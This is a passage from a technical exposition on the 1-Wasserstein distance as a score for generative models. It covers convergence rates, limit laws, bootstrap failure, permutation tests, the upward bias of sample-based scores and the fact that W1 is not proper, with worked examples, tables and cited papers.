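A thinly populated region affects the W2 rate as a gap would until the sample is large enough. Suppose a thin bridge holding 0.1 per cent of the mass connects two equal clusters. The share of points to the left of the middle fluctuates by about 0.5/√n. While this is larger than 0.001, the surplus in one cluster exceeds the mass of the bridge, so some mass has to cross the bridge's whole length and the W2 error falls like n^(−1/4). Once n is well above 250,000, the surplus fits inside the bridge and the W2 error falls at the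 standard rate, n^(−1/2). The W1 error falls at the standard rate in both cases.

### Smoothness and the raw sample

If a density has no heavy tails, making it smoother does not improve the rate at which P_n converges in W1, because the standard rate is already the best possible. Smoothness also has little effect on the constant. J1 is 0.5 for equal atoms at 0 and 1, a very rough distribution, and 0.39 for the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

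Most of the error comes from broad imbalances, such as 52 per cent of the points falling in the lower half of the distribution, and a smooth density does nothing to prevent them.

Someone who knows that P is smooth could, however, smooth the sample, commonly by replacing each point with a narrow symmetric bump and adding the bumps up. This produces a density, but its mean is the same as the sample's, so by the dual form its W1 distance from P is at least the error of the sample mean. For a standard normal P, the error of the mean is about 62 per cent of the raw sample's W1 error, so smoothing with symmetric bumps could remove at most about 38 per cent of the W1 error and would not change the rate.

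### No estimator beats the standard rate over ordinary classes

An estimator is any rule that turns n data points into a distribution, such as training a generator on them. No estimator, however elaborate, can guarantee a faster rate than bumps, and two normal distributions are enough to show this.

The standard normal and a copy shifted to the right by 1/√n are 1/√n apart in W1 distance. Given n samples known to come from one of the two, the best test compares the sample mean with the midpoint between the two true means. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the midpoint is only half a standard deviation from either true mean. The test therefore picks the wrong distribution 31 per cent of the time, for every n.

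By the triangle inequality, the distances from any estimator's output distribution to the two normals add up to at least 1/√n, so the output cannot be close to both. If it were reliably much closer than 1/(2√n) to the true normal, then choosing the nearer normal would identify the true one more reliably than the best possible test. The overlap of the two sampling distributions implies that the estimator's mean error, averaged over the two cases, is at least 0.31/√n.

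Both normals are infinitely smooth, so no smoothness condition that admits them can improve the rate. On a bounded interval, the same argument works with a slight tilt of the density, with a slope of order 1/√n, instead of a shift. Knowing the exact family improves the constant. If P is normal with standard deviation 1 and only its mean is unknown, the normal distribution with the same standard deviation centred on the sample mean has an expected error of 0.80/√n.

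The argument fails when a shift of size 1/√n is easy to detect. Suppose P is uniform on [0, θ] and only the width θ is unknown. If one candidate has width 1 and the other has width 1 + 1/√n, a sample of n points from the wider one has about √n points beyond 1, and any one of them rules out a width of 1. The largest observation can serve as an estimate of θ, and it is too low by θ/(n + 1) on average. The W1 distance between two such uniform distributions is half the difference in width, so the mean W1 error of the fitted distribution is θ/(2(n + 1)). For θ = 1 and n = 100 this is 0.005, compared with 0.031 for the raw sample. For n = 10,000 it is 0.00005, compared with 0.0031.

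This is possible because the density has a sharp edge and we know that P is exactly uniform. If P is only approximately uniform, the estimate converges to the wrong distribution, and the raw sample eventually becomes more accurate.

### The dimension at which smoothness starts to help

Statisticians judge estimators against the minimax rate of a class of distributions, which is the best rate an estimator can guarantee across the whole class. If the class is defined by moments alone, the raw sample is hard to improve on. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, prove matching upper and lower bounds in a very general setting and conclude that the raw sample typically attains the minimax rate. They add that smoothing the sample to reduce its variance can, in many cases, improve the error by at most a constant factor. A cleverer method therefore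 cannot improve the slow rates for heavy tails without further assumptions.

For smooth densities, the rate depends on the dimension. *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* (Niles-Weed and Berthet, 2019) studies densities on the d-dimensional unit cube that stay above some positive constant. The smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives a density has. The minimax rate is n^(−1/2) for d = 1, whatever the smoothness, and n^(−(1+s)/(d+2s)) for d ≥ 3. For d = 2 it is n^(−1/2), up to a factor of at most log n. An estimator built from wavelets, which describe a density by its variation at successively finer scales, achieves these rates, with the extra log n factor when d = 2.

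| Dimension d | Exponent, s = 0 | Exponent, s = 1 | Exponent, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (up to a logarithm) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Smoothness thus starts to improve the exponent in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times the data at s = 0 but about 25 times at s = 2. The raw sample does not benefit, since its error in ten dimensions shrinks like n^(−1/10) however smooth the density is. A smoothed estimate does better by filling in the empty space between points. On the line, the undetectable shifts and tilts keep the exponent from exceeding one half, so the formula for higher dimensions, which would give (1 + s)/(1 + 2s), does not apply.

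Niles-Weed and Berthet credit the W1 rates for smooth densities to earlier work, some of which came from the theory of GANs. Liang's *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities* (2017) proposes a modified GAN estimator that exploits the smoothness of the density, and shows that its rate exponent is close to optimal when the dimension is large. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) derives minimax rates that depend on the smoothness of both the target density and the functions available to the discriminator. In the dual form of W1, those functions are all the ones with slope at most one.

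On the line, requiring the density to stay above a positive constant matters little for W1 but a lot for W2. With this requirement, the W2 rate is n^(−1/2). Niles-Weed and Berthet prove that without it, no estimator can guarantee a W2 error better than order n^(−1/4), however smooth the densities are.

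## How much does the sampling error vary, and what can be inferred from it?

An evaluator usually has only one sample of real data, and its error can be far from the mean error. For uniform data, W1(P_n, P) differs from its mean by more than 40 per cent in about three samples out of ten, whatever the sample size.

### The limit law

The limit law is defined using the Brownian bridge B, which is the limit of √n(F_n(t) − t) for uniform data on [0, 1] as n grows. At each t, B(t) is normal with mean zero and variance t(1 − t). For s < t, the covariance of B(s) and B(t) is s(1 − t), so errors at neighbouring thresholds usually have the same sign.

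For any other distribution on the line, the limiting curve is B(F(x)). The area between this curve and the axis gives the limit law that del Barrio and colleagues studied in 1999:

√n × W1(P_n, P) → ∫ |B(F(x))| dx.

Bobkov and Ledoux state the limit result for every distribution with finite J1. The limit is never negative and has a longer tail on the right than on the left, so it is not normal.

For the uniform distribution, whose limiting mean is 0.313, Janson's survey *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* also lists a mean square of 7/60, which gives a standard deviation of 0.136, or 43 per cent of the mean. By the survey's formula for the distribution function, about 15 per cent of samples have an error below 60 per cent of the mean, 16 per cent have one above 140 per cent, and one in 30 has one more than twice the mean. With 1,000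 points the mean error is 0.0099, and one sample in 20 has an error above 0.0184. More data reduces the mean and the standard deviation at the same rate, so the relative spread stays the same.

The relative spread is larger for two equal atoms at 0 and 1. The error is the same at every threshold between the atoms, so averaging over thresholds does not reduce the spread. As the sample size n grows, √n times the Wasserstein-1 error converges in distribution to half the absolute value of a standard normal variable, with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.30.

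### When the generator is wrong

Where F(x) exceeds G(x) by much more than the sampling noise, F_n(x) − G_n(x) is almost certainly positive too, so taking its absolute value changes nothing. The noise keeps its sign and can cancel with noise at other thresholds. Where F and G are equal, the absolute value makes all the noise positive, so it adds to the estimated distance.

For independent samples of n real and n generated points, let D(x) = B₁(F(x)) − B₂(G(x)), where B₁ and B₂ are independent Brownian bridges. Let s(x) be 1 where F > G and −1 where F < G. Then

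√n × (W1(P_n, Q_n) − W1(P, Q)) → ∫ s(x)D(x) dx over {F ≠ G} + ∫ |D(x)| dx over {F = G}.

*A Central Limit Theorem for Wasserstein type distances between two different laws* (Berthet, Fort and Klein, 2017) proved a normal limit for many transport costs, but not for W1. The absolute value has a corner at zero, which makes the limit depend on where F and G agree. *Weak convergence of empirical Wasserstein type distances* (Berthet and Fort, 2019) then covered W1 for smooth distributions with light enough tails. Its formula omits the sign s(x), which is needed if F and G cross but not if one lies above the other throughout.

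If F and G agree only at isolated points, the second integral vanishes and the limit is normal. Its variance has a simple form in terms of the dual function u, the function with slope between −1 and 1 whose averages under P and Q differ most. To first order, the error of the estimate is the error in the average of u over the real sample minus the error over the generated sample. With n real and m generated points, the standard error is therefore

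√(Var u(X)/n + Var u(Y)/m), where X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q.

An evaluator can construct u from the two samples and estimate both variances. For a standard normal P and a generator shifted by 0.5, u is x or −x. With 1,000 points in each sample, the standard error is 0.045, so a 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.088.

If a generator is right except in the top tenth of the distribution, both integrals contribute, so the limit has a normal part and a skewed, positive part. The positive part makes the estimate too high on average.

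The normal approximation works only when the difference between F and G is large compared with the noise, so it is least reliable for the best generators. In the yes/no example with true probabilities 0.50 and 0.60, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 0.157 for samples of 20. A normal approximation to the score would put 26 per cent of its probability below zero, although a distance cannot be negative. With 2,000 points in each sample, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the approximation is good.

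### Why the bootstrap is unreliable

The bootstrap estimates the variability of a statistic by treating the sample as if it were the population. For W1, one draws n points with replacement from the real sample and m from the generated sample, computes the distance between the two new samples, and repeats this many times.

If the generator is perfect, F − G is zero everywhere, but the bootstrap starts from F_n − G_m, which is not zero. This difference stays of the same order as the resampling noise as the samples grow, so the bootstrap distribution does not converge to the right limit.

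For two uniform samples of 1,000 points each, the mean distance is 0.0140. If each sample is resampled, the mean distance between the two resamples is 0.0198, which is √2 times as large, because resampling adds as much noise as the data already contained.

A common bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled distances. With continuous data, no real point coincides with a generated one, so every resampled distance is positive. The interval for a perfect generator therefore never contains the true distance, which is zero. If F and G coincide only over part of the line, the same problem affects that part's contribution to the distance.

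One remedy is to draw subsamples of k points, with k much smaller than n and m. Their noise, of order 1/√k, is much larger than the spurious starting difference, and the results can be rescaled to the full sample size. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) describes subsampling as computationally demanding for Wasserstein distances. The computation is less of a problem on the line, where each distance only requires sorting.

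### What a permutation test does instead

A permutation test checks only whether P and Q are the same. If they are, and all the points are independent, every assignment of the labels "real" and "generated" to the points is equally likely. The test pools the n + m values, then repeatedly relabels n of them at random as real and recomputes the distance. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. Rejecting equality when the p-value is at most 0.05 gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time, for any sample size and any P.

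In the worked example in the first section, the real values were 1, 2, 4 and 9, the generated values were 0, 3, 5 and 6, and the distance was 1.5. These eight values can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. The resulting distances range from 1.5 to 4.5 and average 2.33. The observed distance is the smallest of these, so the p-value is 1 and the data give no evidence against the generator.

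Resampling without replacement from the pooled data avoids the bootstrap's problem because it forces the two distributions to be equal. For the same reason, it doesn't give a confidence interval for W1(P, Q) when they differ. A small p-value is evidence that the generator is wrong, but with enough data even a negligible error produces one. A large p-value may only mean that the samples are too small to detect an error.

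Sometimes an evaluator wants to show that two distributions are similar. *A Central Limit Theorem for Lp transportation cost* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2018) derives a test of similarity from a limit theorem for Wasserstein distances of order p > 1 and uses it to assess the fairness of algorithms. For W1, when the normal limit applies, the evaluator can check whether the upper end of a confidence interval for the distance is below a chosen tolerance.

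### Guarantees for bounded data

The limit laws are approximations for large samples, and their constants depend on P. For data in an interval of length L, there are bounds that require no other knowledge of P. Moving one of the n points shifts a mass of 1/n by at most L, so it changes W1(P_n, P) by at most L/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of independent variables that no single variable can change much, then gives

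probability that W1(P_n, P) exceeds its mean by t or more ≤ exp(−2nt²/L²).

With n = 1,000 and L = 1, the bound falls to 5 per cent at t = 0.039. For uniform data, the error exceeds its mean by more than just 0.0085 in one sample in 20, so the bound is about four and a half times too wide. This is because it is calculated as if every point could affect the error as much as one that moves across the whole interval.

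*Simple Bounds for the Convergence of Empirical and Occupation Measures* (Boissard, 2011) bounds the distance itself using the largest vertical gap between F_n and F. If the data lie in an interval of length L, the area between the curves is at most L times this gap, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the probability of a large gap for every n. For L = 1, the probability that W1(P_n, P) exceeds t is therefore at most 2exp(−2nt²). Boissard states this for the whole line, but bounding the area by the gap requires data in an interval of length at most one.

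In *Bounding Quantiles of Wasserstein Distance Between True and Empirical Measure*, Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019) find the best possible large-sample bound on the α-quantile of W1(P_n, P), the value that the error stays below with probability α, for distributions on [0, 1]. The distribution with the largest α-quantile is a mixture of the uniform distribution and two equal atoms at 0 and 1. This mixture approaches the two atoms alone as α approaches 1, and the uniform distribution as α approaches 0. At the 95 per cent level, the atoms alone give practically the largest value, 0.98/√n.

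| Data in [0, 1], n = 1,000 | Value that W1(P_n, P) stays below with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.018 |
| Worst distribution (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.031 |
| Bound from the largest gap (Boissard) | 0.043 |
| Upper bound on the mean plus McDiarmid's inequality | 0.055 |

By the triangle inequality, W1(P_n, Q) differs from W1(P, Q) by at most W1(P_n, P). With 1,000 real points in [0, 1], an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that using the sample changes the distance by no more than about 0.031. This bound holds for all generators at once, including those trained on the same 1,000 points. Reducing it to 0.01 requires about 9,600 points.

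For unbounded data, a condition on the tails has to replace the interval. For the standard normal distribution, a result in Bobkov and Ledoux implies that W1(P_n, P) differs from its mean by r or more with probability at most 2exp(−nr²/2). At n = 1,000, the deviation is therefore below 0.086 with at least 95 per cent probability, a wide margin at about twice the mean of 0.041.

### Comparing two generators

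When an evaluator scores two generators against the same real sample, the errors in the two scores are correlated. Separate confidence intervals do not reflect this correlation, so the relevant measure of uncertainty is the standard error of the difference between the scores.

On the line, the normal limit supplies it, provided that each generator's distribution function agrees with F only at isolated points. Let u₁ and u₂ be the dual functions for the two generators, and Y₁ and Y₂ their outputs. With n real points and m from each generator, the variance of the difference is approximately

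Var(u₁(X) − u₂(X))/n + Var(u₁(Y₁))/m + Var(u₂(Y₂))/m.

Suppose P is standard normal, n is 1,000 and m is very large. If the generators are copies of P shifted by 0.30 and 0.25, u₁ and u₂ are the same function, so the error from the real sample cancels in the difference between the scores, and the better generator almost always gets the better score. If the shifts are 0.30 and −0.25, an error in the real sample's mean raises one score and lowers the other. The difference between the scores has a mean of about 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.063, so the worse generator gets the better score about 21 per cent of the time.

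In higher dimensions such inference is much harder. Gao and colleagues note that the known normal limit for the squared W2 distance is centred on the mean of the estimate instead of the true distance, and that the joint distribution of two scores sharing a real sample remains unclear. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under P of log(p/q), where p and q are the densities of the real data and the model. The unknown term log p is the same for both models, so subtracting the first model's divergence from the second's cancels it and leaves the average of log q₁ − log q₂ over the real data. Because this is a mean, it has an ordinary confidence interval. Gao and colleagues prove that, among smooth divergences built from the density ratio in this way, only KL and its multiples allow this cancellation.

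One application of the method compares 50 and 100 steps in an image generator that turns noise into pictures. The relative score is −17.02, with a confidence interval from −17.40 to −16.63, which favours 100 steps. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators where lower is better, also favours 100 steps (4.16, against 4.67 for 50 steps), but it comes without an interval.

The method needs the density that each model assigns to a given real data point, which a standard GAN does not provide. Its criterion also differs from W1. If a generator of continuous data is perfect except that it rounds its outputs to two decimal places, it has no density, so the method cannot rank it, although its W1 distance from the true distribution is at most 0.005.

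## Why does the distance between two samples overstate the distance between their sources?

The score W1(P_n, Q_m) is a plug-in estimate of W1(P, Q), which means it is computed from samples in place of the distributions they came from. Its average over many repetitions is at least W1(P, Q), and almost always more. In the yes/no example, where the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.60 and each sample had 20 outcomes, the true distance is 0.10 and the average score is about 0.15. The difference, about 0.05, is the estimate's bias.

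### Why errors do not cancel

At any threshold x, F_n(x) is right on average and so is G_m(x), so the difference F_n(x) − G_m(x) has mean F(x) − G(x). The average size of a random quantity is never less than the size of its average, because positive and negative values cancel in the average but not in the average size. Hence

mean of |F_n(x) − G_m(x)| ≥ |F(x) − G(x)|,

and integrating both sides over x gives

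mean of W1(P_n, Q_m) ≥ W1(P, Q).

The two sides are equal only if sampling noise can never reverse the sign of F_n(x) − G_m(x). They are equal, for example, when every possible generated value lies above every possible real one, because the score is then the difference between the two sample means, which is unbiased. When the distributions overlap, either sign is usually possible at some thresholds, so the bias is positive.

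The dual form offers another explanation. W1(P_n, Q_m) is the largest difference in averages over all functions with slope at most one. If we fixed the best function for P and Q in advance, its averages over the two samples would differ by W1(P, Q) in expectation. But W1(P_n, Q_m) uses the function that best separates the samples themselves, including their chance differences, so it is higher on average. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) uses this argument to prove the upward bias for the squared W2 distance in any dimension. The proof allows the two samples to differ in size and to depend on each other.

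### How large the bias can be

By the triangle inequality, the score exceeds the true distance by at most the sum of the two samples' own errors. Taking averages,

bias ≤ mean of W1(P_n, P) + mean of W1(Q_m, Q) ≤ J1(P)/√n + J1(Q)/√m,

where J1(P) and J1(Q) are the values of J1 for the two distributions. The bias therefore disappears as both samples grow, provided both distributions have a finite mean. If both values of J1 are finite, it shrinks at least as fast as the standard rate.

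A sharper bound uses the baseline distance, which is the average distance between two independent samples of the same distribution. For samples of sizes n and m from P, the difference between their distribution functions at x has mean zero and variance F(x)(1 − F(x))(1/n + 1/m). In large samples its average size is again √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Integrating over x gives

baseline distance ≈ √(2/π) × J1 × √(1/n + 1/m).

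For two samples of 1,000 points each from the standard normal distribution, the baseline is 0.058. Each sample is on average 0.041 from the distribution itself. The baseline is less than the sum of the two samples' distances from the distribution because the samples sometimes deviate from it in the same direction.

The bias is never larger than the baseline distance. To see why, imagine a third sample of m real points, each paired with one of the m generated points according to the cheapest plan for turning P into Q. The average gap within a pair is W1(P, Q), so the third sample is on average at most W1(P, Q) from the generated one. Its average distance from the n real points is the baseline distance. The triangle inequality then gives

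W1(P, Q) ≤ mean of W1(P_n, Q_m) ≤ W1(P, Q) + baseline distance.

Papp and Sherlock use this pairing to prove that, for W2 and equal-sized samples, the average score differs from the baseline by at most the true distance.

*Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (Kansal, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, with deliberately distorted versions. In units of 0.001, the W1 distance for jet mass was 0.28 between two undistorted samples (the baseline), 0.6 when one sample lacked the tail of the distribution, and 2.1 when one was smeared. The bias is at most the baseline, so it could account for up to about half of the score for the missing tail, but at most about an eighth of the score for smearing.

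### The baseline depends on both sample sizes and on the data

Political scientists use W1 to compare the opinions of voters with those of their representatives. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, warns that small groups can look divided when they are not, and gives the example of 500 citizens and 50 representatives on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. If both groups come from a population spread evenly over the 11 positions, J1 is about 4.2 and the baseline distance is 0.50 points. With 500 representatives, it would be 0.21 points. A researcher comparing countries by these distances could therefore mistake a small parliament for an unrepresentative one.

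Hung also criticises estimating the baseline by splitting one group into two halves, because the halves differ in size from the groups being compared. Two halves of 250 citizens would give a baseline of 0.30 in this example, which is too low for a comparison of 500 with 50.

The baseline also varies with the spread of the data, through J1. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can produce random values from a given distribution, by comparing 100 answers from a model with 10,000 reference values. One task asks for a draw from a Poisson distribution with rate 18, which is often used for counts of events. A language model that did this perfectly would still have an average W1 score of about 0.55. Another task asks how many of six components fail an inspection, when each fails with a probability between 0.03 and 0.06. A perfect model would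 have an average score of about 0.05 on this task. Raw scores on the two tasks are therefore not comparable, and *UnpredictaBench* instead reports how many standard deviations each score lies above an estimated baseline.

### Unlimited generated samples leave the real data's part

A generator can often produce as many outputs as an evaluator wants, while the real data set has a fixed size. For a perfect generator and n = 1,000 real points from a standard normal distribution, the baseline formula gives the following average scores.

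| Generated points m | Average score of a perfect generator |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 |
| No limit | 0.041 |

Increasing m from 1,000 to 10,000 removes most of the generator's sampling noise, and further increases have almost no effect. The remaining 0.041 is the average distance from the real sample to its own source.

The same holds for imperfect generators. If the real sample is held fixed and only the generated one varies, the argument about absolute values shows that W1(P_n, Q_m) averages at least W1(P_n, Q). Averaging over real samples as well gives

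mean of W1(P_n, Q_m) ≥ mean of W1(P_n, Q) ≥ W1(P, Q).

The first gap closes as m grows. The second depends only on n, so only more real data can reduce it.

### The bias fades as the generator gets worse

The bias depends on how the difference between F and G compares with the noise. At a given threshold, let d = F(x) − G(x) be the true difference, and let

s² = F(x)(1 − F(x))/n + G(x)(1 − G(x))/m

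be the variance of the noise. In large samples F_n(x) − G_m(x) is roughly normal with mean d and variance s², and the average size of such a variable is

s√(2/π) × exp(−d²/(2s²)) + |d| × (2Φ(|d|/s) − 1),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The average score is the integral of this expression over x. The table shows how it compares with the true difference.

| True difference (multiples of s) | Average measured difference (multiples of s) | Excess (multiples of s) |
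|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.001 |

Once the true difference is three times the noise, the average is almost exactly right.

For small d, the average measured difference is approximately √(2/π) × (s + d²/(2s)). A small true difference has very little effect because it enters only through d². It increases the measured difference when the noise has the same sign and reduces it when the noise has the opposite sign. When d is much smaller than s, the two cases are almost equally common and their effects nearly cancel.

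An exact calculation with one point in each sample shows the same pattern. Jang, Won and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, study the times of random events, such as the firing of a nerve cell. Suppose two cells fire at the same average rate, with a mean wait of one second, but the second cell starts Δ seconds late. The true W1 distance between the distributions of their first firing times is Δ. According to the formula that Jang and colleagues derive, the average distance between one observed time from each cell is

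Δ + e^(−Δ).

The bias is therefore e^(−Δ). For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the average measured distance is 1.005, hardly more than the baseline of 1. For a delay of 3 seconds, it is 3.05, within 2 per cent of the true distance.

### A shifted normal generator

Suppose the real data are standard normal and the generator's distribution is the same but shifted by δ, so the true distance is δ. With 1,000 points in each sample, numerically integrating the formula for the average measured difference gives these values.

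| True distance δ | Average score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

At δ = 0.2 the bias is about 1 per cent of the true distance. At δ = 0.02 the bias is twice the true distance, and the average score is only 0.002 higher than a perfect generator's. That difference is far smaller than the score's variation between pairs of samples, so a single score could not reveal the generator's error.

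The sample size determines which errors count as small. Near the median, the noise in F_n − G_n has a standard deviation of about 0.7/√n, and a shift of δ moves the distribution function by about 0.4δ. The two are comparable when δ is near 1.8/√n, which is 0.056 for n = 1,000. At that sample size, the bias is 8 per cent of the true distance when δ = 0.1. Keeping it at 8 per cent requires 4,000 points in each sample for δ = 0.05 and 100,000 for δ = 0.01.

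The bias also depends on where the generator is wrong. Suppose it reproduces the standard normal distribution exactly up to the 90th percentile but moves the top tenth of the mass one unit to the right. The true distance is 0.1, the same as when the whole distribution is shifted by 0.1, but the average score is about 0.149, compared with 0.108 for the shift. Below the 90th percentile F and G are equal, so the noise there adds 0.048 to the average score. This part of the bias shrinks only at the standard rate, however large the error in the tail. Such differences in bias are one reason a generator can score better than another that is closer to the true distribution.

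### Consequences for reading scores

Progress late in training can look like a plateau. Suppose the generator in the shifted-normal example keeps halving its error.

| Change in true distance | Change in average score | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.202 to 0.108 | 47% |
| 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.108 to 0.072 | 33% |
| 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.072 to 0.061 | 15% |
| 0.025 to 0.0125 | 0.061 to 0.059 | 4% |

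The generator improves by the same factor each time, but the last improvement would be almost invisible on a plot of the score. A flat curve near the baseline may therefore mean either that the generator is still improving or that it has stopped at an error too small to measure with these samples.

Papp and Sherlock describe a similar plateau in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that runs a random process until its outputs follow a chosen distribution. At each step, they use the squared W2 distance to compare the outputs of many runs with a sample from that distribution. The estimated distance levels off at a positive baseline even though the true distance tends to zero. They subtract this baseline to get estimates that tend to zero on average as the process converges. An evaluator working on the real line can also estimate the baseline and subtract it. However, the bias shrinks as the true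 distance grows, so subtracting the full baseline generally removes too much when the generator's distribution differs from the target.

Scores at different sample sizes are not comparable either. With 1,000 points in each sample, a perfect generator of standard normal data scores 0.058 on average. With 10,000 points in each, a generator shifted by 0.05 scores 0.051 on average. A reader who found these two scores in separate publications would conclude that the second generator was better. Both sample sizes have to be the same for every score being compared, because the baseline depends on both.

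Ratios of scores usually understate ratios of true errors. A shift of 0.2 is four times as large as a shift of 0.05, but with 1,000 points in each sample its average score is only 2.8 times as high. It is ten times as large as a shift of 0.02, but its average score is only 3.4 times as high. This happens whenever the bias makes up a larger share of the better generator's score, as it does for these shifts. The jet data probably show the same effect. The score for smearing was 3.5 times the score for the missing tail, but the true distances differ by a larger factor if sampling error makes up a larger share of the smaller score.

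## Can a wrong generator score better than the correct one?

A wrong generator can score better on average than the correct one when the real sample is small, because the upward bias of a sample-based score is larger for some generators than for others. Most of the examples below allow the generator unlimited outputs, so their results are not caused by a shortage of generated data. The score in these examples is W1(P_k, Q), the distance from k real observations to the generator's exact distribution.

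### A point mass against the true distribution

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, set out a condition that a distance should meet before anyone ranks models by it. A distance d is k-proper if, for every true distribution P and every alternative Q,

mean of d(P_k, P) ≤ mean of d(P_k, Q),

where P_k consists of k independent observations from P. Under a k-proper distance, a modeller who knows P cannot improve the expected score by submitting something else. The idea comes from forecasting, where statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score.

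W1 is not k-proper. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and k = 1. A generator that always outputs 1/2 has an average score of 1/4, the mean distance from a uniform observation to the midpoint. The true distribution scores worse, with an average of 1/3, the mean distance between two independent uniform points. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also simulated larger samples and found that a generator with mass 1/k on each of the points 1/(k + 1), 2/(k + 1), …, k/(k + 1) scored better than the true distribution for k up to 25. They conclude that W1 favors models with too little spread.

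### The median of the possible samples

The general reason is that W1 adds up absolute differences. At a given threshold x, the score depends on |F_k(x) − G(x)|, where F_k(x) varies from sample to sample and G(x) is fixed. The average of this difference is smallest when G(x) is the median of F_k(x), but the correct generator has G(x) = F(x), which is the mean of F_k(x).

The number of observations at or below x is a whole number, so its median is also a whole number except at isolated thresholds. Since kF(x) generally isn't a whole number, the two usually differ. Therefore, for every continuous P and every k, some wrong distribution has a strictly lower average score than P.

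As x increases, the median of F_k(x) rises from 0 to 1 in k steps of height 1/k, so the best-scoring generator has k atoms of equal mass. By the quantile formula, the j-th atom is at the median of the j-th smallest observation. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) proves the matching result for any finite collection of distributions on the line, which is that a distribution minimises the weighted average W1 distance to them exactly when its distribution function is a median of theirs at every x.

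For uniform data, the average scores are as follows.

| Observations k | True distribution | Best k atoms | Advantage of the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.2500 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.2292 | 0.1953 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0998 | 0.0963 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.03136 | 0.03124 | 0.4% |

The best-scoring generator also cuts off the tails, because it has no atom above the median of the largest observation. With ten observations from a standard normal distribution, it never produces a value outside ±1.50, although 13 per cent of the true mass lies there. With 1,000 observations, the limits are ±3.20, and 0.14 per cent of the true mass lies outside them.

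### Leaving out a rare outcome

Suppose an outcome has probability 0.05 and the evaluator has ten observations. A generator that never produces this outcome is wrong by 0.05. Its score is the outcome's share of the sample, which averages 0.050. The correct generator's score is the gap between that share and 0.05, which averages about 0.060.

The rare outcome is absent from 60 per cent of such samples. On those, the wrong generator scores zero and the correct one scores 0.05. The wrong generator does worse on the other 40 per cent, but its average score is still better. Omitting the outcome gives the best average score as long as more than half of all samples lack it. This holds for samples of up to 13 observations if the outcome has probability 0.05, and up to 68 if it has probability 0.01.

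Any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality can fail in this way, not just W1. *Wasserstein medians* points out that, for such a distance, if more than half the weight in a collection falls on one distribution, that distribution has the smallest average distance to the collection. Here the collection consists of all possible samples, and more than half the weight falls on one distribution, "ten ordinary outcomes", which we can call R. Replacing P by R lowers the distance by d(P, R) on more than half the samples, and by the triangle inequality it raises the distance by at most d(P, R) on the rest. So no distance that satisfies the triangle inequality can be k-proper for distributions like these, whatever k is.

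### Biased gradients

The same problem affects training. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes the gradient (slope) of a loss on a small sample, moves the parameters slightly downhill, and repeats with a new sample. This works well when the sample gradients average out to the gradient of the true loss. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows that the sample gradients of W1 may not average out to the true gradient.

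The proof uses yes/no data. Let p be the true probability of yes, q the model's probability, and S the share of yes outcomes among k observations. The true loss |p − q| has slope +1 when q is too high and −1 when it is too low. The sample loss |S − q| has an average slope of 2 × P(S < q) − 1, which is zero where q is the median of S. Gradient descent on the sample loss therefore moves q toward the median of S instead of its mean p.

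| True probability p | Observations k | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 |

With one observation, the average slope is 1 − 2p for every value of the model's current probability q. For p = 0.6 the slope is −0.2, so q rises until it reaches 1.

Bellemare and colleagues prove three results for every Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1, raised to the p-th power. First, for any sample size there are two yes/no distributions for which the average sample gradient is wrong by at least 2e^(−2), about 0.27. Second, the minimum of the average sample loss is in general not the minimum of the true loss. Third, for any sample size there is a random outcome for which the best-scoring model is deterministic, as in the first and third rows of the table.

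Bellemare and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the possible values were 0, 1 and 10. The model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability, so it could not match the target exactly. They trained it by gradient descent from ten random starting points and measured the results by the true W1 distance to the target. With one observation per step, training on sample W1 produced a model that put most of the probability on 0. This model was farther from the target in W1 than the one fitted with the KL divergence, which ignores how far apart the values are.

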